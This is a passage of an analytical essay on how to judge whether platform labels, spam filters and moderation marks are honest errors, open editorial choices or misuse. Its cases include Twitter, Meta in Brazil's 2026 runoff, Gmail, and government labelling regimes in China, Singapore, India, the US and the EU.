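The fourth premise is that whoever decides what gets marked has motives to misuse that power. A social network has competitors, its owner has critics, and governments can regulate it. Proving that a company acted on such a motive is much harder than finding one, because a biased mark and a mistaken one look the same to the person who receives them.

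### Five questions to ask about a bad mark

When a platform marks something that seems harmless, there are three possible explanations. The company may have made an error, with its system applying a mark that its own rule doesn't call for. It may have made an open editorial judgement, as when a vegetarian forum hides beef recipes under a rule that every member can read. Or it may have misused the mark for a purpose it doesn't admit.

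| | Honest error | Open editorial judgement | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company apply its stated rule? | No, by accident | Yes | No, or only as a pretext |
| Did it treat like cases alike? | Usually, unless the fault hits one group harder | Yes, by the published standard | No |
| Who benefited? | Nobody in particular | Whoever the rule openly favours | The company or its allies |
| How fast did it correct the mark? | Soon after it learned of the problem | It had nothing to correct | Late, or only after publicity |
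| Did its explanation hold up? | Yes, and it fits the records | It gave the reason in advance | No, it changed or conflicts with the facts |

Almost any error benefits somebody, so the fact that a company benefited is weak evidence of misuse. How quickly it restores an account is also weak evidence, because a company will act quickly once reporters call, whether it made a mistake or was caught in misuse. The company's explanation is often the best evidence. A company can find out why its system acted, so if its explanation changes, either it spoke before it knew or it is hiding something.

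### Twitter's marks on a rival and a broadcaster

In December 2022, weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company stopped people from posting links to many of the servers that make up Mastodon, a rival network. Anyone who tried saw a notice that Twitter or its partners had identified the link as potentially harmful. The dispute began with an account that tracked Musk's private jet. Twitter had banned the account, and it had moved to Mastodon. Twitter had just adopted a rule against sharing people's live locations, which would have allowed it to block links to that account alone. Instead it blocked whole servers, most of whose pages had nothing to do with the jet. The tracker also had pages on Facebook and Instagram, but Twitter didn't block those sites as a whole.

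A few days later Twitter published a rule against promoting certain other networks, including Mastodon, and withdrew it within about a day when users objected. The rule was self-serving, but Twitter was open about its purpose. The earlier notice was worse in one respect, because it gave readers false information about the safety of a link. Of the cases here, this one is closest to plain misuse.

In April 2023 Twitter labelled NPR, the American public radio network, "US state-affiliated media", a term it had used for outlets such as Russia's RT. Twitter's published policy gave NPR as an example of an outlet that did not fit the term, because NPR has editorial independence. Twitter then deleted NPR's name from the policy. Under the policy, Twitter would also not recommend accounts that carried the label. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, conceded in an email to an NPR reporter that the label might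 not be accurate, and Twitter changed it to "government-funded". NPR, which gets under 1 percent of its budget directly from the federal government, stopped posting. Later that month Twitter removed such labels from all accounts, including RT's.

This case is easy to judge because Twitter made its decision openly, and anyone could compare the label with the rule. If Twitter had stopped recommending NPR without adding a visible label, NPR would have had to work out from its traffic that something had happened.

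### A column about Facebook

On 4 April 2024 the Kansas Reflector, a small non-profit news site, published a column by a documentary maker who complained that Facebook had refused to let him promote his film about climate change. Within hours, Facebook removed every post that linked to the Reflector and warned people who tried to share its articles that the site was a security risk. It restored most of the links later that day, but kept the column blocked for longer and also blocked links to other sites that republished it. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, apologised for what he called a security error and said it had nothing to do with the criticism.

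The evidence leans towards error but does not rule out revenge. The timing of the block and the way it followed the column from site to site look bad for Meta. But a security system that had wrongly flagged something on the page would also have blocked the column on each site. A company that wanted to bury the column would also have gained little by removing the news site's entire archive, which made the column far better known. Meta never published a technical account that outsiders could check.

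### Gmail and campaign email

The longest dispute of this kind concerns a spam filter. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms During US Election 2020*, Iqbal and colleagues (2022) opened 102 accounts with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, subscribed them to the mailing lists of presidential, Senate and House candidates, and collected more than 300,000 emails over five months. Gmail sent 67.6 percent of right-wing candidates' emails to spam, compared with 8.2 percent of left-wing candidates' emails. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of left-wing candidates' emails to spam, by 20.4 and 14.2 percentage points respectively.

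Republicans treated the Gmail figure as proof of censorship and mostly ignored the figures for Outlook and Yahoo. Google replied that its filter learns from what users do, such as marking a message as spam. If so, the gap could arise without anyone at Google choosing it, provided one side's campaigns send more mail that people don't want. Outlook and Yahoo leaned the other way, which shows that filters can differ sharply by party without a common political motive, though it doesn't rule out a motive at any one company.

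The Republican National Committee sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail sent nearly all the committee's emails to spam at the end of each month, when fundraising brings in the most money. Because a surge in volume is a common sign of spam, the timing is consistent with either deliberate suppression or filter error. The judge dismissed the suit in 2023, finding that the committee had not adequately alleged bad faith, and dismissed an amended version in 2024. The Federal Election Commission had meanwhile rejected a complaint about the same conduct.

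In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to Google's parent company. He cited reports that Gmail marked messages with links to WinRed, the Republican fundraising platform, as suspicious while letting through similar ones with links to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. He warned that partisan filtering might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices. Google said it applied the same objective signals to all senders. The security journalist Brian Krebs then reported that WinRed's mail reached spam traps, unused addresses that have never been signed up for anything, far more often than ActBlue's did.

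If that is right, the two platforms' emails were not comparable, and a neutral rule would mark them unequally. The regulator's letter was an accusation and did not establish that Google had favoured anyone.

### Brazil's election, October 2026

The incumbent president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, faced Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and the son of a former president, in a runoff on 25 October. Bolsonaro had led the first round by 47 percent to 45. The dispute was mostly about restrictions that Meta's systems had placed on accounts, advertising and reach, in some cases after marking something internally as suspicious. Hardly any of it concerned labels that voters could see.

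Lula's campaign complained to Brazil's Superior Electoral Court on 10 October. Wallace, Dias (2026), in *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil’s Runoff Presidential Election*, and Abrão (2026), in *Meta admite falhas em conta de Lula e nega interferência nas eleições*, describe its main allegations, some of them from later filings:

- Meta had disabled the campaign's advertising account in September and restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts.
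- Bolsonaro's videos got 2.6 times as many views as Lula's, although he had fewer followers.
- Automatic translation had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a future prisoner into one calling him a future president.
- Meta's AI assistant made campaign images for "Flávio" with his ballot number but refused to do so for Lula.
- Meta had failed to act against networks of fake profiles.

On 16 October, Meta gave a separate explanation for each problem it addressed. It said the advertising account had gone down for just over an hour on 23 September, during an automated sweep for fraudulent advertisements that posed as government programmes. The system mistook a genuine campaign advertisement for a fraudulent one, then wrongly counted earlier restrictions as serious violations and blocked the account. Meta was running the sweep under an agreement with the federal government's lawyers, and it said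 the agreement was made in the expectation that stricter filters would catch some legitimate advertisements.

On the images, Meta said that its filter blocked clear mentions of either candidate, including "Lula" and "Flávio Bolsonaro", but could miss a common first name next to a ballot number. Both "Flávio" and "Luiz" got through. This explanation is plausible, and it shows how a list that looks even-handed can work unequally. The gap mostly helped Bolsonaro, because supporters call him Flávio but call his opponent Lula. Meta said it closed the gap the same day, but Dias reports that the assistant went on producing images of Bolsonaro with little encouragement.

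Dias also writes that when a columnist asked the assistant why it had treated the candidates differently, it replied that it had treated them unequally. That reply is poor evidence, because a chatbot has no reliable access to the reasons for its filter's decisions.

*Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that Meta attributed the odd view counts to a fault that froze them in more than 100 countries while distribution continued normally. But Meta didn't address why its systems had recommended Bolsonaro's Instagram and WhatsApp channels, a practice that the electoral court had ruled illegal. The same day, the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo published leaked internal messages in which employees acknowledged that Lula's campaign had been unable to pay to promote certain posts, while engineers blamed system failures.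 The messages support both sides because they confirm the restriction but also show staff blaming faults in private.

### What the court ordered and what it found

The judge in charge of the case, Marco Aurélio Bellizze, had already accepted part of the complaint on 15 October and ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later the court found Meta's first response insufficient and gave it 24 hours to prove that it had complied. MercoPress' *Meta races the clock to prove to Brazil’s electoral court* (2026) reported that the daily fine would otherwise double. By then Bolsonaro's campaign had also complained of unfair treatment, according to EFE's *El Tribunal Electoral de Brasil da 24 horas a Meta* (2026).

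Meta replied on 20 October with a list of 17 measures, including the two-hour human review of advertising restrictions, and again denied any bias. Brazil's electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta had not fully complied and had not explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. They also argued that the errors differed by candidate, and that this undermined the claim that the errors were merely technical.

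Federal prosecutors brought a separate civil suit on 21 October. They cited more than a thousand cases of disproportionate moderation and asked for human review of such decisions, with a fine of 500,000 reais per account if Meta fails to comply (Nery, *MPF pede à Justiça que Meta restaure contas suspensas durante período eleitoral*, 2026). Meta's Oversight Board also criticised recurring failures, citing both Lula's advertising accounts and the No Kings page (The Rio Times, *Meta Oversight Board Flags 2 Election Errors*, 2026).

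Lula won the runoff with 51.8 percent of the valid votes. On 10 November the electoral court unanimously fined Meta 7.5 million reais for disobeying its orders. The total covers three days at 500,000 reais and six at a million (Macia, 2026, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens*). Meta had answered late and incompletely, replaced the court's deadlines with its own and filed reports in English. Bellizze wrote that nobody could say Meta had deliberately tried to unbalance the election, because that would take "robust proof" from a different kind of proceeding.

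The figures Meta gave to the court showed that its assistant had refused 24.7 percent of requests for images supporting Bolsonaro and 98.1 percent of those relating to Lula. Bellizze acknowledged that the company had narrowed the difference but found that it had not proved equal treatment. The case therefore clearly answers one of the five questions, since Meta did not treat like requests alike. It doesn't show whether the difference was intentional, and the court kept the technical documents on the algorithms sealed, so outsiders can't test Meta's explanation.

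Another possible sign of a slant comes from Dias's organisation, CTRL+Z, which collected more than 1,100 reports of blocked or restricted accounts, over 90 percent of them from Lula's supporters. But reporting was voluntary, and Lula's campaign had taken up the issue, so his supporters had more reason to report. Meta said that about 70 percent of its measures on Lula's accounts followed court orders, as Morales (2026) reported in *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias*. Neither number shows how Meta would have treated the same conduct by the other side.

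### The suspension of No Kings

No Kings, the American protest movement, held a national day of action on 17 October 2026 to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. Meta suspended the movement's Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time. The account came back after about 90 minutes, but the organisers could not post until after 5 p.m., according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026).

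Just after 6 p.m. Andy Stone, now Meta's vice-president of communications, blamed a high rate of posting, sharing or commenting and said the action was "clearly taken in error". The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day Stone gave a different reason. He said security systems had detected a tool built on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags at a rate that rose about fourfold in bursts on the day of the protest.

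Meta's first explanation was about posting, while the later one is about reading. The later one is more specific, and automated reading at speed resembles the mass copying of data that security systems try to stop. Meta could support it with its logs. But Meta offered it only after the coalition had challenged the first explanation, and it moved some of the blame from Meta's system to the account. Meta therefore does badly on the fifth test, whether or not the later explanation is true.

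Legum describes the suspension as one of a series of "errors" that affected critics of President Trump, including Albanian groups that protested against a resort planned by his son-in-law. He also lists Meta's donations to Trump's inauguration and ballroom. Those facts provide a motive, but a list of only Trump's critics can't show that Meta's mistakes affected them more often than other users.

Coincidences are also more common than they seem. Suppose that a platform wrongly suspends one in 1,000 active political accounts each day, and that reporters follow 50 groups, each with 10 important days a year. That makes 500 chances a year for a wrongful suspension on an important day, and the probability of at least one is about 39 percent. The real risk could be higher, because systems that look for bursts of activity are most likely to make mistakes on the busiest days.

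### Why automation makes intent hard to prove

An investigator can ask who deleted a post and why, but this is harder to answer when a classifier deleted it. The people involved chose training examples, thresholds or the timing of a sweep, perhaps months earlier, and may not have seen the post. A company can also favour one side without instructing the system to do so, by fixing the bugs that hurt its friends first. Each bug would be a genuine error, so an investigator could detect the preference only from the order of the repairs.

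Staff cuts make this worse. In November 2026 several unnamed Meta employees told the Guardian that layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. One said they had several times taken a problem to a team and found that the team was gone, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). The employees said that the AI systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and often remove acceptable posts. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one who said that even people with contacts inside the company struggle to reach anyone who can help.

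According to bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), some of the staff went further and suggested that opaque AI can obscure contentious moderation decisions. This is usually called plausible deniability, because the company can attribute any decision to the software and nobody outside can show otherwise. The employees spoke anonymously, amid layoffs that gave them a grievance, and they described an opportunity for misuse, not an instance of it. Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and that claims of enforcement based on politics are "baseless", and it again pointed to its tests of the newer systems.

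The bdnews24 summary adds that Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many a month. Some of the rise may be because more people now know where to report them, and the count doesn't show how many of the accounts had broken a rule.

### Comparing similar accounts

Researchers may not be able to establish a company's intent, but they can test whether it treats accounts unequally. They can pair accounts that are similar in size, age, posting rate and type of content but support different sides, and then see which ones the platform restricts.

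A researcher might test 1,000 such pairs and find that the platform treats both accounts the same in 940, which is no evidence of bias either way. In the other 60 it restricts only one account, and in 40 of those it is the left-leaning one. If politics made no difference, each of the 60 would be like a coin toss, and the left-leaning account would be the one restricted in 40 or more of them less than 1 percent of the time. The researcher would have good evidence of unequal treatment, though not of its cause.

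When comparing how a platform treats different groups, it is hard to decide which characteristics to match. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that Twitter users who had shared pro-Trump hashtags in the 2020 election were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended afterwards as those who had shared pro-Biden ones. The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when groups of Republicans rated the sites' quality, so a neutral rule against misinformation would also have produced a gap. A comparison that ignores conduct can therefore suggest bias where there may be none. However, using the platform's own record of violations to measure conduct may hide bias, because any bias in enforcement would also affect that record.

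Experiments avoid part of this problem. People who asked Meta's assistant for the same poster with only the candidate's name changed ran a crude experiment, and Iqbal and colleagues did something similar when they signed the same new accounts up to both parties' mailing lists. Swapping names works well for a chatbot that answers anybody, but less well for measuring reach, which depends on an account's history and followers. In Brazil, a good comparison would also have needed to separate the restrictions that courts ordered from those that Meta chose, and only Meta held all the data.

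### Is a label the company's own speech?

A defender of the platforms can accept that the treatment is unequal and still deny that anybody has a right to complain. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority also explained that a platform engages in expression, much like a newspaper editor, when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to achieve a balance of views it prefers.

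On this reasoning a slanted label may be lawful speech, and the proper remedy is criticism. The argument has force because a government that could order a platform to label fairly would first have to decide what counts as fair, and officials have their own favourites.

However, the comparison with an editor fits open judgement better than it fits misuse. A newspaper attacks a rival openly, whereas Twitter told readers that links to a rival were unsafe. Ferguson's letter to Google relied on this difference by invoking the law on deception rather than a right to neutral treatment. American courts have so far been unreceptive to such arguments. When the conservative group PragerU sued YouTube for hiding some of its videos behind a filter meant for sensitive material, a federal appeals court held in 2020 that the First Amendment does not bind YouTube, and that the company's statements about supporting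 free speech were opinions, not promises it could be sued over.

Mei (2026) argues in *The Disintegration of Free Speech* that since the 1970s the Supreme Court has moved from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editorial autonomy. Once courts treat ranking, labelling and suppressing posts as editorial judgement, almost any law regulating these practices presumptively violates the First Amendment. Mei thinks this leaves a choice between state censorship and private autonomy, with no way to deal with concentrated power over communication, and calls for a theory that can address that power. The argument is strongest where speakers have no alternative, as with a browser warning that nearly everyone sees. It is weaker as a guide to action, because the state could still use any new power for its own ends.

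Automation may also unsettle the doctrine. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, asked in a separate opinion whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI tool determine what counts as hateful. The question is awkward for companies, because to claim an editor's protection they have to say that their labels express their own judgement. In Brazil and in the No Kings case, Meta defended itself by saying that its labels did not express its own judgement.

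## Misuse by governments, and the legal limits on it

*Moody* limits only American governments, and even their officials can influence a platform without issuing an order. A government can influence labels by passing a law that dictates them, informally pressuring the company, or shaping the standards and lists that the software uses. Laws are the easiest to see because governments normally have to publish them.

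### China's duty to mark suspected AI content

Since 1 September 2025, platforms in China have had to tag AI-generated posts. An English translation of the rules appears in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). (AGORA is an online archive of AI laws.) Platforms must sort posts into three grades:

1. If a hidden mark in the file shows that AI made it, the platform tags the post as AI-generated.
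2. If there is no such mark but the user declares AI content, the tag warns that the post might be AI-generated.
3. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, the tag warns that the post is "suspected" of being AI-generated.

In the third case the platform decides alone, using its own detector. It must also write information about the content into the file, so a mistaken suspicion can travel with a picture to other platforms.

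Officials can affect how many posts get the "suspected" tag, without choosing which ones, by making one kind of mistake more expensive than the other. Suppose that missing an AI-made post costs a company nine times as much as wrongly tagging a human-made one. The company then minimizes its expected costs by tagging every post that is more than 10 percent likely to be AI-made. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50 percent. In general, the threshold is W ÷ (W + M), where W is the cost of a wrong tag and M is the cost of a missed post.

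China's regulators have so far publicised penalties for missing AI labels. In February 2026 they ordered platforms to remove more than 13,000 accounts and 543,000 items without labels, according to *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026). In April they summoned the operators of three ByteDance products over poor labelling, according to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026).

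*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (OCPL, 2026) found that, after about ten months of enforcement, obviously synthetic videos still circulated without labels, while writers and digital artists complained that platforms had flagged their own work as AI-generated. Some artists livestreamed themselves drawing to prove that they were human. The report also found that China has no binding standard for how well a platform must detect AI content, so each company sets its own threshold.

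The rules forbid harming others' lawful rights through improper labelling, but they include no complaint procedure for authors whose work is wrongly labelled. A Chinese law article, *Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations*, lists the lack of remedies as one of the rules' defects and calls for principles for handling wrong labels.

OCPL's account includes no example of officials ordering a false tag on a particular post. They would hardly need to, since they can order platforms to remove content. The tag matters more as a model for other governments, because a state can use it to make platforms cast doubt on many posts without judging any of them itself.

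### Singapore's ministers as labellers

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 (POFMA) allows a minister who considers a statement false to have an official office issue a correction direction. The author may leave the post up but must add a notice stating that it is false or linking to the government's account of the facts. A targeted correction direction requires a platform to show such a notice to every user who saw the post.

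The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) counts 92 cases, 146 correction directions and 39 targeted correction directions. By then, ministers had never ordered an author to stop communicating a falsehood or a platform to disable access to one, though they had ordered internet providers to block some sites. About 55 percent of the cases between 2020 and early 2023 concerned COVID-19.

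The author must first ask the minister to cancel or vary the direction, and can go to the High Court within 14 days of a refusal, according to Singapore Courts. Filing costs 200 Singapore dollars plus small charges for documents, and the first three days of hearing are free. The procedure is fast and fairly cheap, but the person who ordered the label is also the first to hear the objection. In April 2025 the opposition Singapore Democratic Party asked the Minister for Home Affairs to vary a direction it had obeyed nine months before, saying it wanted to raise the issues ahead of the general election. He refused within four days (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Rejection of Application by the Singapore Democratic Party*, 2025).

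Singapore's highest court upheld the law in 2021, in a ruling summarised in Singapore Courts' *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA*. Three parts of the ruling favour ministers:

- The author has to show grounds for setting the direction aside, because the court presumes that officials act lawfully.
- If a post has several reasonable meanings, the minister may act when only one of them is false.
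- A correction doesn't restrict free speech, because the author can still publish the statement and say that they are contesting the notice.

The second point gives ministers wide discretion. The Singapore Democratic Party had written of "a rising proportion" of local professionals losing their jobs, and the minister's office corrected the claim that "Local PMET retrenchment has been increasing" (PMETs are professionals, managers, executives and technicians). With invented numbers, if job losses fell from 100 among 1,000 workers to 90 among 800, the proportion would rise from 10 to 11.25 percent while the total fell. A party could be corrected for a true sentence about the proportion because some readers would reasonably take it to be about the total. The court allowed the party's appeal in part.

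The third point is correct about what authors may say but leaves out the notice's effect on readers. They tend to believe a post less once it carries a warning, even a mistaken one.

Under the act, preventing a fall in public confidence in the government is in the public interest. A minister can therefore act against a false claim because it damages the government, but has no such reason to act against one that flatters it. If ministers used the power only against damaging claims, the implied truth effect could favour official claims even if every label were accurate.

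Singapore's system is at least open, since the government publishes its cases and authors know who has accused them. Authors can therefore refuse to comply, though they risk prosecution. The activist Kokila Annamalai did not comply with a direction of 5 October 2024. Six days later the minister had Meta and X alert users who had seen her posts, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Minister for Home Affairs Instructs POFMA Office to Issue Targeted Correction Direction* (2024). She contested the charge against her when she went on trial in October 2026. CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) calls the trial the first of its kind.

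### India: from a fact-check unit to automatic removal

India's government gave itself a similar power in April 2023. New rules required platforms to make "reasonable efforts" not to host information about the government that an official fact-checking unit had identified as fake, false or misleading (Reuters, *Indian court seeks govt response on comedian's challenge to IT rule changes*, 2023). A government unit would have judged claims about the government, and platforms would have removed the content it marked instead of labelling it.

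The Bombay High Court struck the provision down as unconstitutional in September 2024. *No protection for misinfo* (Agrawal, 2025) reports that the government appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing that the provision applied only to "intentional misinformation", and asked the court to suspend the judgment during the appeal.

The government has since gained more influence in other ways. Rules in force since 20 February 2026 require large platforms to ask users whether a post is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label synthetic content (Chambers, *Government Notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*). They must also remove content within three hours of an order from the authorities, Hairsine (2026) reported in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*. Platforms that don't comply with such orders risk losing their immunity from liability for what users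 post.

Meta connected its systems to Sahyog, the Indian government's portal for blocking orders, so that its software can remove flagged items without a separate human review. Dureja's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*, citing The Indian Express, reports that the government issued about 195,000 blocking orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube between March and July 2026. That is about 1,275 a day, while Singapore has had 92 cases in total under its law, POFMA. At that pace, and with three hours to act, a platform can hardly examine each order, so the official who flags a post on the portal is in effect the one who labels it.

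Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026) reports that the Indian government counted 298,000 web addresses in its takedown requests, over 82 percent of them flagged by state governments. The government says all the content was linked to cybercrime and other unlawful activity. Users have reported losing posts that supported a student protest movement or criticised the policy on ethanol in fuel. These reports show that some of the removed posts were political, but not how many.

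The minister responsible said in 2025 that only fairly senior officials may issue the orders and that each order must include reasons (MediaNews4U, 2025). An author can complain to the platform's grievance officer and then to a Grievance Appellate Committee (Storyboard18, *Govt issues advisory to digital platforms on unlawful content*, 2025). But Meta doesn't tell Indian users which authority asked for a restriction, though it generally does elsewhere, so they may not know whose reasons to dispute. X challenged the portal itself, lost in September 2025 and appealed (Arvind, *X moves HC against Sahyog portal order*, 2025).

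### Informal pressure: *Murthy* and *Vullo*

American law allows the government much less control over lawful speech, so disputes in the United States are mostly about *jawboning*, when officials informally use threats or inducements to get platforms to act on such speech.

In 2022 Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued the Biden administration, alleging that officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19, the 2020 election and a news report on a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the president's son. White House staff had repeatedly pressed Facebook in 2021 to do more about posts that discouraged vaccination, and administration officials had publicly talked of reforming the law that shields platforms from liability. The health agency CDC had told platforms which medical claims it considered false. The cybersecurity agency CISA had forwarded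 reports of false election posts to platforms during the 2020 campaign, when Donald Trump was president.

A district judge ordered many agencies to stop such contacts, and an appeals court kept a narrower version of the order. In June 2024, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked *standing*, the right to bring the case. To get an order against future conduct, a plaintiff had to show that a platform would probably restrict their posts soon because of a particular official.

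The majority found that link missing. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden ‘Settlement’ Is A Fake Victory* quotes the majority's main reasons. Facebook had expanded its rules on COVID-19 in early February 2021, before the White House began contacting it. Platforms had also told officials several times that posts the officials complained about broke no rules. And the lower court had misread some of the evidence. For example, it described a Twitter portal as a channel for censorship requests, but according to the record, Twitter had offered it after a request about an account impersonating the president's granddaughter.

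The three dissenting justices thought that one plaintiff, the health activist Jill Hines, had shown enough to bring the case, and that officials had coerced Facebook. Two months later, Mark Zuckerberg wrote to the House Judiciary Committee that the administration had "repeatedly pressured" his staff for months over COVID-19 content, but said the decisions were Meta's own. His letter is stronger evidence that officials applied pressure than that the pressure determined what Facebook did.

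A few weeks before *Murthy*, the court unanimously held in *NRA v. Vullo* that officials may criticise speech and try to persuade others not to support it, but may not coerce a private company into punishing it on their behalf. To decide whether pressure is coercive, judges should consider the official's wording and tone, their power over the company, whether they mentioned bad consequences, and whether the company took the message as a threat. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had told insurers that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The court let the case proceed because the NRA had alleged a specific meeting and a specific offer.

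### The consent decree of March 2026

By 2026 the Trump administration was defending the *Missouri* case, although the president had already accused his predecessor of censorship in an executive order. In March the two sides settled with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. The *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening to punish platforms to make them remove or reduce protected posts. It lasts ten years and covers Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube.

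It protects only the accounts of the plaintiffs, who are three individuals and officials of the two states acting in their official roles. The plaintiffs must give the agency at least fifteen business days to correct a violation. After that, a judge can only order the agency to withdraw a statement and declare it void.

Eric Schmitt, who filed *Missouri v. Biden* as Missouri's attorney general and is now a US senator, announced, "We just won." The Washington Post's editorial board praised the consent decree as something future plaintiffs could cite against officials, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.

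Techdirt calls the agreement a fake victory in a case that the states had lost. Officials may still give platforms information and tell them that posts are wrong, which is what the Biden administration had done in Techdirt's view. Neither side admits anything in the agreement. Two of the original plaintiffs had left the case to take senior posts in the government they were suing, so nobody negotiating the agreement had much reason to defend the Biden officials.

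The critics are right that the decree proves nothing about the past. But *Murthy* did not clear the officials either, because the majority never decided whether their conduct was lawful. The decree's lasting value is probably as a model text, but it has two gaps. It doesn't bind White House staff, whose messages were central to the case, and its ban on threats lists removing, deleting, suppressing and reducing posts, but not labelling them. A separate clause forbids the agencies to direct a platform's moderation decisions unilaterally, which would cover an order to add a label. But a threat meant to get a label added may fall outside the ban on threats unless a judge treats labelling as suppression.

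### Pressure to label less

American officials have also pressed for fewer labels. In 2020, after a platform added a fact-check to one of his posts about postal voting, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review how platforms restrict speech. In his second term, the State Department turned to immigration law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes the sequence of events in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

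In May 2025 the US State Department announced visa restrictions on foreigners responsible for, or complicit in, censoring Americans. Its examples were government actions, such as threatening arrests or fining platforms. But in December it instructed consular officers by cable to check whether applicants had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, or trust and safety, and to seek a finding that those who had were ineligible. The same month the department barred five people from the country. They were Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four leaders of organisations that study disinformation or help targets of online abuse. One of the four, Imran Ahmed, was a lawful permanent resident of the United States.

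On 14 July 2026 Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. He accepted that the government may act against foreign officials who use state power to suppress Americans' speech. But he found that the policy also reached private people whose work favours moderation, while people calling for less moderation had no comparable reason to fear it. He therefore concluded that the policy probably violates the First Amendment by discriminating based on viewpoint. The government argued that it was targeting only people who assist foreign censorship, but its lawyer could not connect the four to any foreign government's power. An order of 4 November confirmed that the suspension covers a further paragraph of the policy, according to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, the case page of the Knight First Amendment Institute, which is one of the groups representing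 the plaintiffs.

This puts pressure on the people who supply labels and the evidence for them, so a platform that wanted to keep labelling could find fewer people willing to do the work. Some foreign researchers in the plaintiffs' coalition had narrowed their projects or stopped speaking in public before any court ruled, and the suspension doesn't restore that work.

### Standards that officials can supply

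A government can influence what a platform labels without published orders or threats. The Global Network Initiative warned about an indirect route, in which a company writes an official standard into its system. For example, an official might send guidance on what counts as dangerous medical advice, and an employee would rewrite the policy prompt to match. The Initiative's members also said companies might bargain with governments, deploying or withholding a moderation feature to avoid a penalty or shape future regulation.

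Governments could misuse shared lists in a similar way. The industry's database of terrorist material is closed to officials, but a police officer could refer a video to one member company. If that company judged the video to be terrorist propaganda and added its hash, dozens of other companies could match it without knowing that the police had referred it.

Companies need some official information, because a health agency knows things about a drug recall that a platform doesn't. Participants in the Initiative's discussions suggested that regulators should oversee how moderation systems work but stay out of decisions about content. This is a sensible distinction, but a regulator can influence decisions about content while appearing to respect it. If a regulator demands "better performance on health misinformation", for example, the company has to guess which posts the regulator means.

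### The dispute over the EU's Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act combines all three kinds of influence. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections, civic debate and public health. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for failing to comply.

In a July 2025 staff report, the Republican majority of the House Judiciary Committee argued that the act exports censorship. Platforms usually write one set of rules worldwide, so a rule changed to satisfy EU regulators also applies to users in the United States. The report cited a May 2025 Commission workshop in which an exercise treated the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech.

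The Commission replies that the act applies only to services in the EU and doesn't require platforms to remove lawful content. It is right about removal, but the duty to reduce risks also covers lawful material, such as misleading posts, and the measures that the act suggests include changing moderation and recommendation systems. A platform could satisfy the Commission by labelling or demoting a lawful post, so the reply doesn't fully answer the committee's concern. The committee still has to show that companies changed their worldwide rules because of the act, since companies also have commercial reasons to change them.

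In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health, the Commission can require the largest platforms to assess how their services contribute to the threat and take measures against it. The Commission needs a recommendation from the board of national regulators and must publish its decision. The measures can last three months and be extended for three more. The company chooses the measures, so the Commission cannot directly order it to label particular claims. Under time pressure, though, a company will probably choose whatever it expects the Commission to accept.

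National regulators also approve *trusted flaggers*, expert organisations or public bodies whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first. The platform still decides what to do, but acting sooner may limit how far a post spreads, since reposts on X fall much more after early notes than after late ones. If the flaggers monitored only one side, they could affect what people see even if every report were correct. Flaggers must publish annual reports, and a regulator can withdraw their status.

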